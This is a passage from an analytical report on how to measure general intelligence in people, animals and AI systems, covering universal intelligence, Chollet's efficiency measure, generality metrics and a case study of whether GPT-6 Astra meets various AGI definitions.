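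However, a common scale also needs tasks that get harder in the same order for everyone, which better inputs do not guarantee. The children's average scores fell steeply from level 1 to level 10, with a rank correlation of −0.82. The programs' scores fell much less consistently, and with only ten levels, their correlation of −0.38 could be due to chance. If the order of difficulty differs between children and machines, "level 7" does not describe the same degree of ability in both. This is a serious objection to a single scale based on what animals or children find difficult, but not to a profile that reports each task separately.

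The lack of a body is a smaller problem. A simulated body is enough for many tests, and Astra has controlled real robots in eight configurations, including a humanoid, though safety and mechanical limits kept it from retrying until it succeeded. The way a model controls its body also affects the result. Astra did worse when it had to set the angle of every joint than when it specified where the robot's hand should go. Testers should therefore try several methods of control before attributing a failure to poor understanding, much as they would give a bird a task it can do with its beak.

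The more important difference between animals and machines is evolutionary history. Shevlin and colleagues point out that animal tests can rely on abilities many species share, such as vision, navigation and an interest in food, which a machine need not have. Mitchell's warning about exams applies here too. A dog that finds a hidden treat can usually also recognise its owner and find its way home, but a program that finds it may be able to do nothing else. "Dog-level intelligence" is therefore a misleading grade even for a machine that matches dogs on every test in a battery, because it implies many abilities that nobody tested. Researchers can still directly compare how well dogs and machines do a single task.

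Contamination is a problem here too, since a language model may have read the papers that describe the animal tests. Changing the colours and positions of objects makes memorised details less useful, and the Animal-AI library has over 12,000 tests of object permanence alone. But a model might still recognise the general design of a test and recall what the successful animals did.

A tester can check whether a model is repeating a published answer by changing the test so that the answer is wrong. In the hard test of object permanence, the experimenter moves a treat behind a screen in a container and secretly leaves it there, so the right choice is to look behind the screen. If the container is transparent and the treat is still visible inside when it comes out, the right choice is the container. A model that still chooses the screen is probably repeating an answer from its training data.

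## Generality measured apart from capability

Percentiles, working hours and animal test batteries all define difficulty relative to humans or other animals. Some researchers have looked for measures that would put a person, a rat and a program on one scale without using any of them as the standard.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed experts' informal definitions of intelligence into a formula. They treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. An environment is anything that answers an agent's actions with observations and rewards. The agent has to learn from rewards because a tester can't assume that it understands instructions, which is also why animal researchers use food. The formula is:

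Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is an environment. The sum (Σ) covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
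- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that earned full reward only in the simplest environment would score 0.125, while one that earned full reward only in the other two would score 0.032.

Chess therefore adds almost nothing to Deep Blue's score. If the shortest description of chess took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add about 10⁻³⁰¹. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation. That learner ranks below one that also records the previous step, because only the second can learn to alternate between two actions when the reward depends on switching.

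The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter chose weights that reward Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. After 2, 4, 6, 8, a sensible person predicts 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter care more about good reasoning than about success in any one case. In their example, a player wins $10 each of the first twelve times he says "yes" and is shot the thirteenth time. "Yes" was still the intelligent answer, even though a player who missed the pattern might have said "no" and lived.

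*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor to give simpler environments more weight. The objection is strong, because a good rule for choosing between explanations does not show that simple environments matter more. The weighting also narrows the range of environments that affect the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100.

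Complexity is also different from difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe an extremely complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. This environment is trivially easy, but it has a tiny weight in their measure of universal intelligence because its description is long. An agent's score therefore doesn't show how hard a problem it can solve.

### The choice of reference machine

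Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, because K is not computable. Proving that a program is the shortest that produces a given output requires ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general method for determining which of those will run for ever. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) approximated it by testing agents on a random sample of environments.

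A second problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, so K depends on the choice of reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Legg and Hutter say that this choice hardly matters, because one machine can imitate another by running a translating program. Switching machines therefore adds at most the translator's length to any complexity, and for reasonable machines the translator is short.

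However, the formula turns an added length into a multiplied weight, so a 20-bit translator could change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective" for this reason. For example, on a machine designed so that a single bit encodes all of chess, chess would have a weight of 1/2. Because the weights cannot sum to more than 1, Deep Blue would earn at least half of the highest possible score if it won nearly every game.

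Legg and Veness found that minor changes to their own simple machine gave similar results. This suggests that scores may not vary much between ordinary choices of machine, but it doesn't contradict the proof, which covers every possible choice. Researchers could agree to use one machine, but the scores would then depend on that choice, much as an IQ depends on its comparison group.

### The anytime test

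Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed a more practical version of Legg and Hutter's measure in 2010. A tester can stop their "anytime test" at any moment, and the result becomes more accurate the longer it runs. Its environments start very simple and become more complex and faster as the subject succeeds. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo later explained that the test uses only environments that can distinguish better subjects from worse ones. The score reflects the complexity and speed the subject reaches, so success in simple environments can't dominate the result as it does in Legg and Hutter's sum.

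In a simplified prototype test, people and some standard learning programs did the same exercises through different interfaces, and the people did not clearly do better. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly, and list possible reasons, including patterns that were too simple, a narrow class of environments and the absence of any social behaviour. They may well be right, since the prototype did not even adapt to the person or program being tested. But researchers who reject a test because people do badly on it are still implicitly using human performance as the standard.

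### Intelligence as efficient learning

The AI researcher François Chollet rejected a universal scale of intelligence in 2019, arguing that human intelligence is specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map but poor at finding the longest one, and they can barely solve puzzles in four dimensions. He concluded that a measure of intelligence has to specify a range of tasks, and he thinks the tasks that matter to people are the only range anyone can currently assess.

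Within that range, he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. Skill alone is poor evidence, because it can come from the developers' own knowledge or from unlimited training data. Put roughly, each task contributes:

(skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the share of the solution that the system has before it starts. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning, measured on the same scale. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the final solution that the best program for the training examples does not supply. If the shortest adequate program for the final test is 1,000 bits long, and the best training program lacks 400 of those bits, the generalisation difficulty is 0.4.

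Suppose two systems reach the same skill on this task and both start with priors of 0.2. One needs experience of 0.3, so its score is the skill multiplied by 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3), or 0.8. The other needs experience of 0.6, so its multiplier is 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6), or 0.5. The formula then averages these scores over all the tasks, giving more weight to the valuable ones. These quantities are based on Kolmogorov complexity too, so a tester can only estimate them.

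Chollet sets several conditions for comparing a person with a machine:

- Both must be able to learn the same range of tasks.
- The comparison must fix a level of skill that both can reach, and measure how efficiently they reach it.
- Both should start with similar knowledge, which the tester should list in full.
- Neither the system nor its developers should know the tasks in advance.

For the third condition, he suggests what infants seem to know from birth about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. That excludes any task that needs language or learned symbols, such as arrows. His ARC puzzles, the first in the series that now includes ARC-AGI-3, follow these rules.

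The third condition is hard to meet with a language model, which was trained on far more text than any person has read. Counting that training as priors lowers the model's score on every task to which the text is relevant, while ignoring it gives the model an unfair advantage. An employer might not care how the training is counted, because a program that can already do the job is at least as useful as one that can learn it quickly. Learning efficiency matters more when the job will change, which is why Nilsson wanted "educable" systems.

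### Capability, spread and generality

Chollet's formula, like Legg and Hutter's, produces a single number, so a modest all-rounder and a brilliant specialist could get the same result. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and four co-authors, Scientific Reports, 2021) separates generality from capability. Its method needs a set of problems and a number for the difficulty of each, but no pass mark, reference group or list of subjects.

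The first step is to plot the share of problems an agent solves, ψ(h), against their difficulty, h. This graph is the agent characteristic curve. Capability, Ψ, is the area under it:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder has a capability of 5. Unlike an average score, capability does not depend on how many easy or hard problems the tester includes.

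The next quantity, M, also takes account of where the successes fall:

M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

Dividing M by Ψ gives the average difficulty of the agent's successes. For an agent that solves everything up to a limit and nothing beyond it, this average is exactly half its capability. The more its successes lie further up the scale, the larger its spread:

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Generality is the reciprocal of spread, 1/S, so it is highest when the agent solves all the easy problems before any hard ones. The table applies these formulas to three agents, each with a capability of 5, on difficulties from 0 to 10.

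| What the agent solves | M | Average difficulty of its successes | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5 | 12.5 | 2.5 | √(25 − 25) = 0 | Infinite |
| Half the problems at every difficulty | 25 | 5 | √(50 − 25) = 5 | 0.2 |
| Only what is above 5 | 37.5 | 7.5 | √(75 − 25) ≈ 7.1 | 0.14 |

If the test's problems are spread evenly over the difficulty range, all three agents score 50%. If four fifths of the problems have a difficulty below 5, the scores become 80%, 50% and 20%, but the agents' capabilities and spreads stay the same.

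To compare tests with different scales, Hernández-Orallo and his co-authors convert spread to a normalised generality between −1 and +1. The first agent in the table gets +1, the second 0 and the third −1. In general, a positive value means the agent does better on easier problems, and a negative value means it does better on harder ones.

High generality makes an agent predictable. If a fully general agent solves a problem, it also solves every easier one. If an agent's success rate instead falls gradually with difficulty, following a cumulative normal curve, its spread is the standard deviation of that distribution. An agent with a capability of 10 and a spread of 2 would then solve about 84% of problems at difficulty 8 and 16% at difficulty 12.

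The formulas can also be applied to the savant and the all-rounder from the start of the report, with their five levels as a scale from 0 to 5. The savant solves 40% of the problems at every level, which gives a capability of 2 and a spread of 2.4. The all-rounder solves everything up to level two, which gives a capability of 2 and a spread of 0. The spread reveals the savant's narrowness without any list of subjects. The equal capability is more surprising, since the savant does arithmetic that the all-rounder could never do. The hardest problem an agent can solve has to be read from the curve, because capability in this sense does not measure it.

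The curve is also the same for the savant and for a careless student who gets a random 40% of answers right at every level. Sorting the failures by subject would tell them apart, but the tester would then need a list of subjects after all.

### Results for people, animals and programs

Hernández-Orallo and his co-authors applied the method mostly to existing data. In some tests they calculated difficulty from a property of the problem, such as the size of a maze, and in others from how well other subjects had done.

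| Test | Subjects | Source of difficulty | Mean normalised generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | The problem | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | The problem | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | People, macaques, 6 neural networks | The problem | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Odour memory | 10 rats | The problem | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Physical tasks | 53 orangutans | Others' results | 0.74 | 0.13 |
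| Herrmann's test battery | People, chimpanzees, orangutans | Others' results | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| Arcade games | 23 AI systems, one human reference | Others' results | 0.83 or 0.88 | −0.17 or −0.01 |

Each participant tried 23 mazes, looking for a route that collected as many dots as possible. Capability and generality were almost unrelated. Sixty-six participants, about 13%, did better on the harder mazes than on the easier ones. Some individuals were very general, although no single factor explained more than 12% of the variation in the group. A population can therefore lack a strong general factor even if some of its members are highly general.

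**Letter series.** The difficulty of each series was measured by a version of Kolmogorov complexity that also counts running time. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series built on regular steps but failed easier ones with a different pattern. The generality measure also wrongly ranked a program that always answered "a" above those that always gave another letter, because "a" happened to be the answer to a few easy problems.

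In a test of object recognition, subjects saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two clear pictures matched it. People had the highest capability and the highest generality. On the least distorted pictures, people and macaques were always right more than 60% of the time, but none of the networks were. The correlation of 0.92 between capability and generality is weak evidence that the two go together, because it comes from eight groups and a narrow range of difficulties. If a test's hardest problem is not very hard, a capable subject solves nearly everything and so automatically looks general.

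**Odour memory.** Rats had to tell a new smell from up to 71 they had already met. Their success depended only slightly on the number of smells to remember, so their curves were nearly flat. Researchers usually score this test by how many correct answers a rat gives in a row, which assumes that its memory has a fixed limit. The flat curves suggest that it has no such limit.

Except for object recognition, these tests show that capability and generality can vary largely independently. Even the letter-series correlation of 0.32 means that capability accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in generality. The rat data add little evidence because, with only ten animals, a correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7.

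In a comparison of 140 trials, people and some simple learning programs had similar capability, but the programs were more general. Overall, though, people tended to be more general than the animals and programs tested with them.

The results also bear on Detterman and Daniel's finding, known as Spearman's "law of diminishing returns", that mental tests correlate less among more able people. Hernández-Orallo and his co-authors found no overall tendency for more capable subjects to be less general. However, this is a different question from Spearman's, because they measured the generality of each individual rather than correlations across a group.

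Another argument is that limited resources favour generality. An animal with six units of effort could do three tasks that require one, two and three units. If it took on a task that required five, it could do only one of the others. The argument depends on all tasks being equally common and equally rewarded. When rewards differ, a surgeon who neglects easy paperwork to do one difficult operation may be using her effort very well.

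### Who sets the difficulty

Low generality can mean that an agent performs unevenly or that the tester's measure of difficulty is wrong, and the formula does not show which. For example, the rats with flat curves may have had patchy memories, but more likely the number of smells was a poor measure of difficulty for a rat.

Changing the measure of difficulty can change which systems count as general, even if their answers to the same questions stay the same. Hernández-Orallo and his co-authors assessed 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species, using two measures of how difficult each flower is to classify. One was the share of the flower's ten nearest neighbours that belong to a different species, and the other was the number of steps a decision tree needs to classify the flower.

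| | Difficulty from neighbours | Difficulty from steps |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable program | A neural network | A linear discriminant |
| Most general program | A tree with Bayesian leaves | A support vector machine |
| Correlation of generality with capability | −0.32 | 0.11 |

Deriving difficulty from other subjects' results avoids choosing a formula, but it partly predetermines the generality score. If "easy" means that most of the group succeeded, most of the group will do well on easy tasks by definition. That probably explains why mean generality in the first table is at least 0.74 wherever difficulty came from results, but at most 0.54 elsewhere. The orangutans' 0.74 is therefore not evidence that they are more general than the people who did the mazes.

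Difficulty for people only partly predicts difficulty for machines. On the letter series, a measure of difficulty from computing theory fitted people's results fairly well (mean generality 0.45) but fitted those of many programs written for the task less well. On object recognition, the least distorted pictures were reliably easy for primates but not for the networks. These programs and networks are from an earlier generation, so the size of the gap may not apply to current models.

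A measure of generality needs a scale of difficulty that doesn't depend on the machine being tested. If each machine had its own scale, on which a problem counted as hard whenever that machine failed it, every machine would be perfectly general and the measure couldn't distinguish between them. A human scale is a reasonable choice for a manager who wants to know which tasks to delegate. If a model has low generality on that scale, she can't infer from its success at a hard task that it can do the ones she finds easy, even if its failures would look orderly on some other scale.

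### Generality relative to a distribution of tasks

*The Relativity of AGI* argues that there is no generality without a stated distribution of tasks, meaning how likely each task is to come up. The paper defines AGI by nine conditions, including breadth, transfer and robustness, each of which holds only for a given set of tasks, distribution, performance measure and budget. Its first theorem is that a system can be AGI under one distribution but not under another.

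The proof compares two distributions that each contain a single task, one the system does well and one it does badly. The proof is valid but has little bearing on generality, because a test with one task doesn't measure breadth. The practical question is how much the result changes between distributions that people might reasonably choose.

A second theorem concerns small changes to the distribution of tasks. Suppose a system counts as broad if it fails on no more than 5% of tasks, and it currently fails on 4%. Moving slightly more than one percentage point of the distribution onto a task it cannot do would disqualify it. The change only has to exceed the gap between the system's failure rate and the permitted rate, so a system that never failed on the original tasks would still count as broad after any change of up to five points. The paper says that "arbitrarily small" changes can disqualify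 a system, but its proof requires a change larger than the permitted failure rate.

The paper also shows that if a system must do well under every possible distribution of tasks, only its worst task counts, because one of those distributions consists entirely of that task. The system with eight percentiles from 99 to 10 would then score 10. Universal intelligence avoids this by fixing one distribution, but its scores then depend on the choice of reference machine.

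Plotting success against difficulty makes the mix of easy and hard problems irrelevant, but the mix of subjects at each difficulty still matters. If arithmetic and drawing made up 90% of the problems at every level instead of 40%, the savant's capability would rise from 2 to 4.5 and his spread would fall from 2.4 to 1.5. The all-rounder's results would not change, because he solves every kind of problem up to level two. High generality is therefore useful evidence that a verdict will hold when the mix of subjects changes, provided the original test included them all.

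Chojecki (2025) is more hopeful in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, arguing that if a system's scores change only gradually between similar test batteries, testers can cover a whole region of tasks with enough well-chosen batteries. Suppose a score can change by at most 0.5 points for each unit of distance between batteries. A system that scores 80 on one battery would then score between 75 and 85 on any other within ten units of it. The reasoning is sound, but the paper has no data to show that scores behave this way. The programs in the Animal-AI arena did much worse when only the colours changed, so a change that seems small to a person can greatly affect a machine's score.

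### Demand scales for language models

A newer approach rates each task by what it requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses written rubrics that define levels of demand on several general scales. Language models apply the rubrics to questions from existing benchmarks, which makes it practical to rate many questions. The ratings give a profile of what each benchmark requires, and plotting a model's success rate at each level of demand gives a profile of its abilities on the same scales.

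Several scales are better than one for predicting whether a model will succeed. Suppose a question needs level 4 reasoning and level 2 knowledge, and a model usually succeeds up to level 5 in reasoning but only level 1 in knowledge. The question and the model both average 3, so a single scale would suggest that the model has a fair chance, but comparing reasoning and knowledge separately suggests that it will probably fail because it lacks the knowledge.

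The paper also uses "assessors", separate programs trained to predict from a task's ratings whether a given model will succeed. Their accuracy helps show whether the scales are any good. If the ratings predict results on tasks the assessor has never seen, the scales capture something about difficulty for machines, even if people would rank the tasks differently. The scales may capture little more than patterns specific to familiar benchmarks if the predictions are accurate only on questions from those benchmarks.

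People still write the rubrics, so every profile will omit any demand they have not thought of. In the earlier arithmetic example, two sums with the same digits could be equally demanding on any scale of mathematics, but one could be much harder for a model because of how software split the numbers into tokens. The model that rates the questions might give both sums the same rating. Checking its ratings against human ones would not expose the error, because people do not see tokens, but an assessor's failed predictions might.

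## Deciding whether the threshold has been crossed: the case of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and within days two executives described it as AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He expected people to later date the creation of AGI to about this time, possibly to this model. On September 7 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

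*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Both also had a commercial interest in the answer, since Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

Much of the dispute is over whether Astra's abilities count as AGI, and critics of the claim do not necessarily doubt that it is a strong model. In the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes the first reaction of Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for attacking AI hype, who thought Astra looked "pretty impressive" and that several reports suggested a genuine advance. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) was more guarded about whether Astra could do advanced real-world tasks without critical errors.

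### Astra's own results and other models' results

The AGI Society, a research body with its own conference and journal, compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. It found that no test is generally accepted. It also collected scores that OpenAI had reported for Astra:

| Benchmark | Score |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 72.6% |
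| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (working from a command line) | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% |

The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so the spread in Astra's scores need not mean that it has a jagged profile, with some abilities weaker than others. The scores also aren't compared with those of any group of people, so they can't show whether Astra reaches the level of the median adult or the 90th-percentile professional.

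For two of the proposed tests, Turing's Imitation Game (the Turing test) and the Lovelace Test, the society's table has "Prior GPT evidence" in place of a result from Astra. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. Scientific American reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, decisively passed the Turing test in 2025. Astra would probably pass too, but this is not certain, because developers might train a newer model to be more capable and also to admit readily that it is an AI, which would make it worse at imitating a person.

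Days after the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. This announcement needs the same care. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model produced the proof and that Astra then put it into a form that a computer can check. The AGI Society treats the proof as evidence about what OpenAI is developing, but warns against crediting Astra with all the abilities of several systems. Independent mathematicians also still had to examine the proof.

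Marcus answered Huang by pointing to a test that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up. It has ten very different tasks, and they agreed that completing at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to writing legal briefs without inventing cases. Three of them call for work worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, and a system must succeed at one or more of these to reach eight. Nobody has published a run of Astra on all ten, and the prize-level tasks would need human judges who agreed on what counts as worthy.

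### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

The most informative independent test of Astra is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore each game to work out its goal and rules, and then plan a solution. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public tried the games, and that the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how few actions they need.

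ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
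| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort did. At the lowest effort setting, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, far above its best result in the Standard one. Runs at higher effort also cost less in most cases, presumably because a model that reasons poorly wastes moves. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% figure and describes the benchmark as saturated.

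Both scores are valid, but they measure different things. People playing the games remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the Provider Adapter arguably gives Astra something people already have. It is probably also closer to the product OpenAI's customers use. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, which makes it better for comparing them. ARC Prize adds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those plainer conditions, and a score of 62.7% does not meet that requirement.

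In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this respect. The baseline excludes people who failed a level, which makes the result more impressive. But this comparison measures only experience gained inside a game, whereas Chollet's definition of intelligence also accounts for what a system knew beforehand.

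Astra's working notes help explain the efficiency. It invented a compact notation for each game's rules, positions and planned moves. One note recorded the turn number and the player's coordinates, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing. In a third harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote a maze solver and later added programs for combat and for predicting guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats those runs as the combined performance of a model and its tools, because the human players had no such help.

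Human testers still cost much less than Astra. ARC Prize paid them about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. At those rates, the $18,817 spent on Astra's best run would pay for about 1,060 completed games, far more than the benchmark contains.

When it launched ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize said that saturating the benchmark would not be proof of AGI, and it repeated the point after testing Astra, saying "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real problems. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that the benchmark measures adaptive problem solving and leaves out many other parts of human intelligence.

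### Astra under each definition

The table below applies the main definitions to Astra alone. An entry of "met" or "not met" is based on Astra's own results. "Untested" means that Astra has no such results, or that they cover too little of what the definition requires.

| Definition | Astra | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that people can ask for an open-ended range of things (Agüera y Arcas) | Met | It takes requests in ordinary language and has results in mathematics, computer use and unfamiliar games |
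| Generality level G.3, several domains (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | Met | The same results |
| Varied problems in varied domains, by a program that controls itself (Pennachin and Goertzel) | Untested | Results cover the variety but not the self-control |
| Employment test | Untested | Robot trials covered set tasks, not whole jobs |
| OpenAI Charter | Untested | No comparison with workers across the economy |
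| High-level machine intelligence | Not met | People play ARC-AGI-3 far more cheaply |
| Over 90% of listed job tasks (2019 survey) | Untested | No trial on the list |
| Metaculus, both questions | Untested | No set of results on all the named tests |
| 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Untested | No comparison with professionals in each occupation |
| Beyond a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields (Amodei) | Untested | A near-perfect score in mathematics, but no comparison with laureates across fields |
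| Median of a high-IQ group | Untested | Nobody has recruited the group |
| Ten domains of *A Definition of AGI* | Untested | No official score |
| Ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | Untested | Many of the tests do not exist yet |
| Competent AGI | Untested | ARC-AGI-3 players were members of the public, not skilled adults |
| Expert-level automation of most non-physical work, including projects of months (METR) | Untested | METR's published time horizons cover earlier models |
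| A profile matching an animal's | Untested | Robot trials included no animals |
| Universal intelligence | Untested | Nobody can calculate it exactly |
| Capability and generality from a difficulty curve | Untested | No published curve |
| Any skill a human can acquire, as efficiently (ARC Prize) | Not met | 62.7% in the harness in which ARC Prize expects an AGI to succeed |
| Marcus–Brundage test | Untested | No run on all ten tasks |

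The two definitions that Astra meets require breadth but set no demanding level of performance. The two it fails cover "every" task or "any" skill, so a single poor result is enough to fail them. Most of the others can't be judged without a broad comparison with people or a battery of tests, which nobody has run. High-level machine intelligence refers to machines as a group, so a cheaper machine or a large fall in the price of running Astra could remove the failure on cost.

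A direct test of Competent AGI would not be very expensive. If testers chose 100 tasks and, for each task, paid 100 skilled adults $50 for an hour's work, the human baseline would cost $500,000. Writing tasks that were not in Astra's training data would be harder than paying for the baseline, and the testers would still have to decide how many of the 100 tasks count as "most".

Some critics also went further than the evidence. Walsh confidently predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may be right, but his prediction is not evidence that Astra fails at such tasks. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, does not believe Astra has achieved AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it against. But the lack of a stable definition is an equally good reason not to conclude confidently that Astra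 falls short of AGI.

Johnson has a better argument against OpenAI's own wording. What counts as "economically valuable work" under the Charter depends on wages, laws and what societies choose to reward, and this criterion undervalues care and ethical judgement. If a country started paying family carers, a system that had passed the Charter's test could fail it without having changed. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", which doesn't specify the people, tasks or tools to use in the comparison.

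### Clear cases without an exact line

Perhaps the demand for an exact definition is a mistake. In a commentary in *Nature* in early 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued that machines with general intelligence already existed. They were writing before Astra's launch. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the main steps:

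1. A system with general intelligence can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.
2. Humans clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, even though any exact line between them would be arbitrary.
3. People judge one another's intelligence from behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head, and should judge machines in the same way.
4. Current language models converse well enough to pass a Turing test and do some things as well as experts, which is more evidence than people ask of one another.

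The second step is correct but doesn't help much with the disputed cases. We can know that one grain of sand is not a heap and a million grains are, and still not know whether 40 grains are. Language models are similarly hard to classify, because they resemble people in the range of things they can discuss but resemble calculators in being superhuman at one task and hopeless at another. Chen and his colleagues need the other three steps to place language models among the clear cases.

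Mitchell's warning about exams applies to the third step, because the same behaviour can be better evidence about a person than about a machine. A conversation is often enough to show that a person has an ability, but holding a machine to the same standard would mean asking for direct evidence of each ability, such as the long-term memory storage for which GPT-5 scored zero.

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher, makes a related objection in the comments on Daily Nous. In principle, an enormous table could list a good reply to every possible conversation. A machine that only looked up its replies in this table would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin concludes that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers, so knowing that a human brain produced an answer is relevant evidence, and using it is not bias. He compares this to recognising an apple, where a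 glance is usually enough, but not if many people in the area have been making convincing fakes.

No real system could work by such a table. There are about 10¹⁴³ possible messages of 100 characters using only letters and spaces, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts that the table is impossible in practice but says the conceptual point stands. He then claims language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce mostly good output while being much smaller than the table. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute. His fruit comparison is more useful because it gives a reason to test machines more thoroughly without deciding in advance that they must fail.

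Maudlin's objection matters for claims about minds, such as the Nature commentary's statement that humans are "no longer alone in the space of general intelligence". A definition of AGI for forecasting employment avoids the objection because it concerns only what a machine can do, and an employer would not care if the machine worked by looking things up.

Another commenter, Daniel Story, found an inconsistency in the commentary. Chen and his colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do, but when critics reply that some of those tasks involve a body, they accuse the critics of favouring humans. They point to Stephen Hawking and to an imagined alien who communicates only by radio, both plainly intelligent. As Story says, the alien might be intelligent and still fall outside their definition. They could fix this by excluding physical tasks from the start, as Morris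 and colleagues do, but they would need to defend that choice.

Their answer on autonomy has the same weakness. They accept that language models do not form their own goals or start work unprompted, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, who answered correctly but only when asked. Will Conner objects that an oracle might be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent, because general intelligence may require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations. A definition that requires autonomy, such as the OpenAI Charter's, would certainly exclude an oracle.

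The commentary also responds to the objection that models need far more examples than children do. It argues that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. This is true of skill, but it does not answer ARC Prize or Chollet, who include efficiency in their definitions. On their view, the slower learner is equally good at chess but showed less intelligence in learning it.

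Kenny Easwaran questions whether humans have general intelligence at all. Turing had a precise idea of a universal computer, one that can carry out any computation that any other can, but Easwaran sees no evidence that Turing thought intelligence could be universal in the same way. Chen and his colleagues set this doubt aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. They can do so if they claim only that language models are about as general as people. They would then have to show how closely the range of tasks that models can do matches the range that people can do, and the Turing test and a selection of expert-level results do not cover enough tasks to show this.

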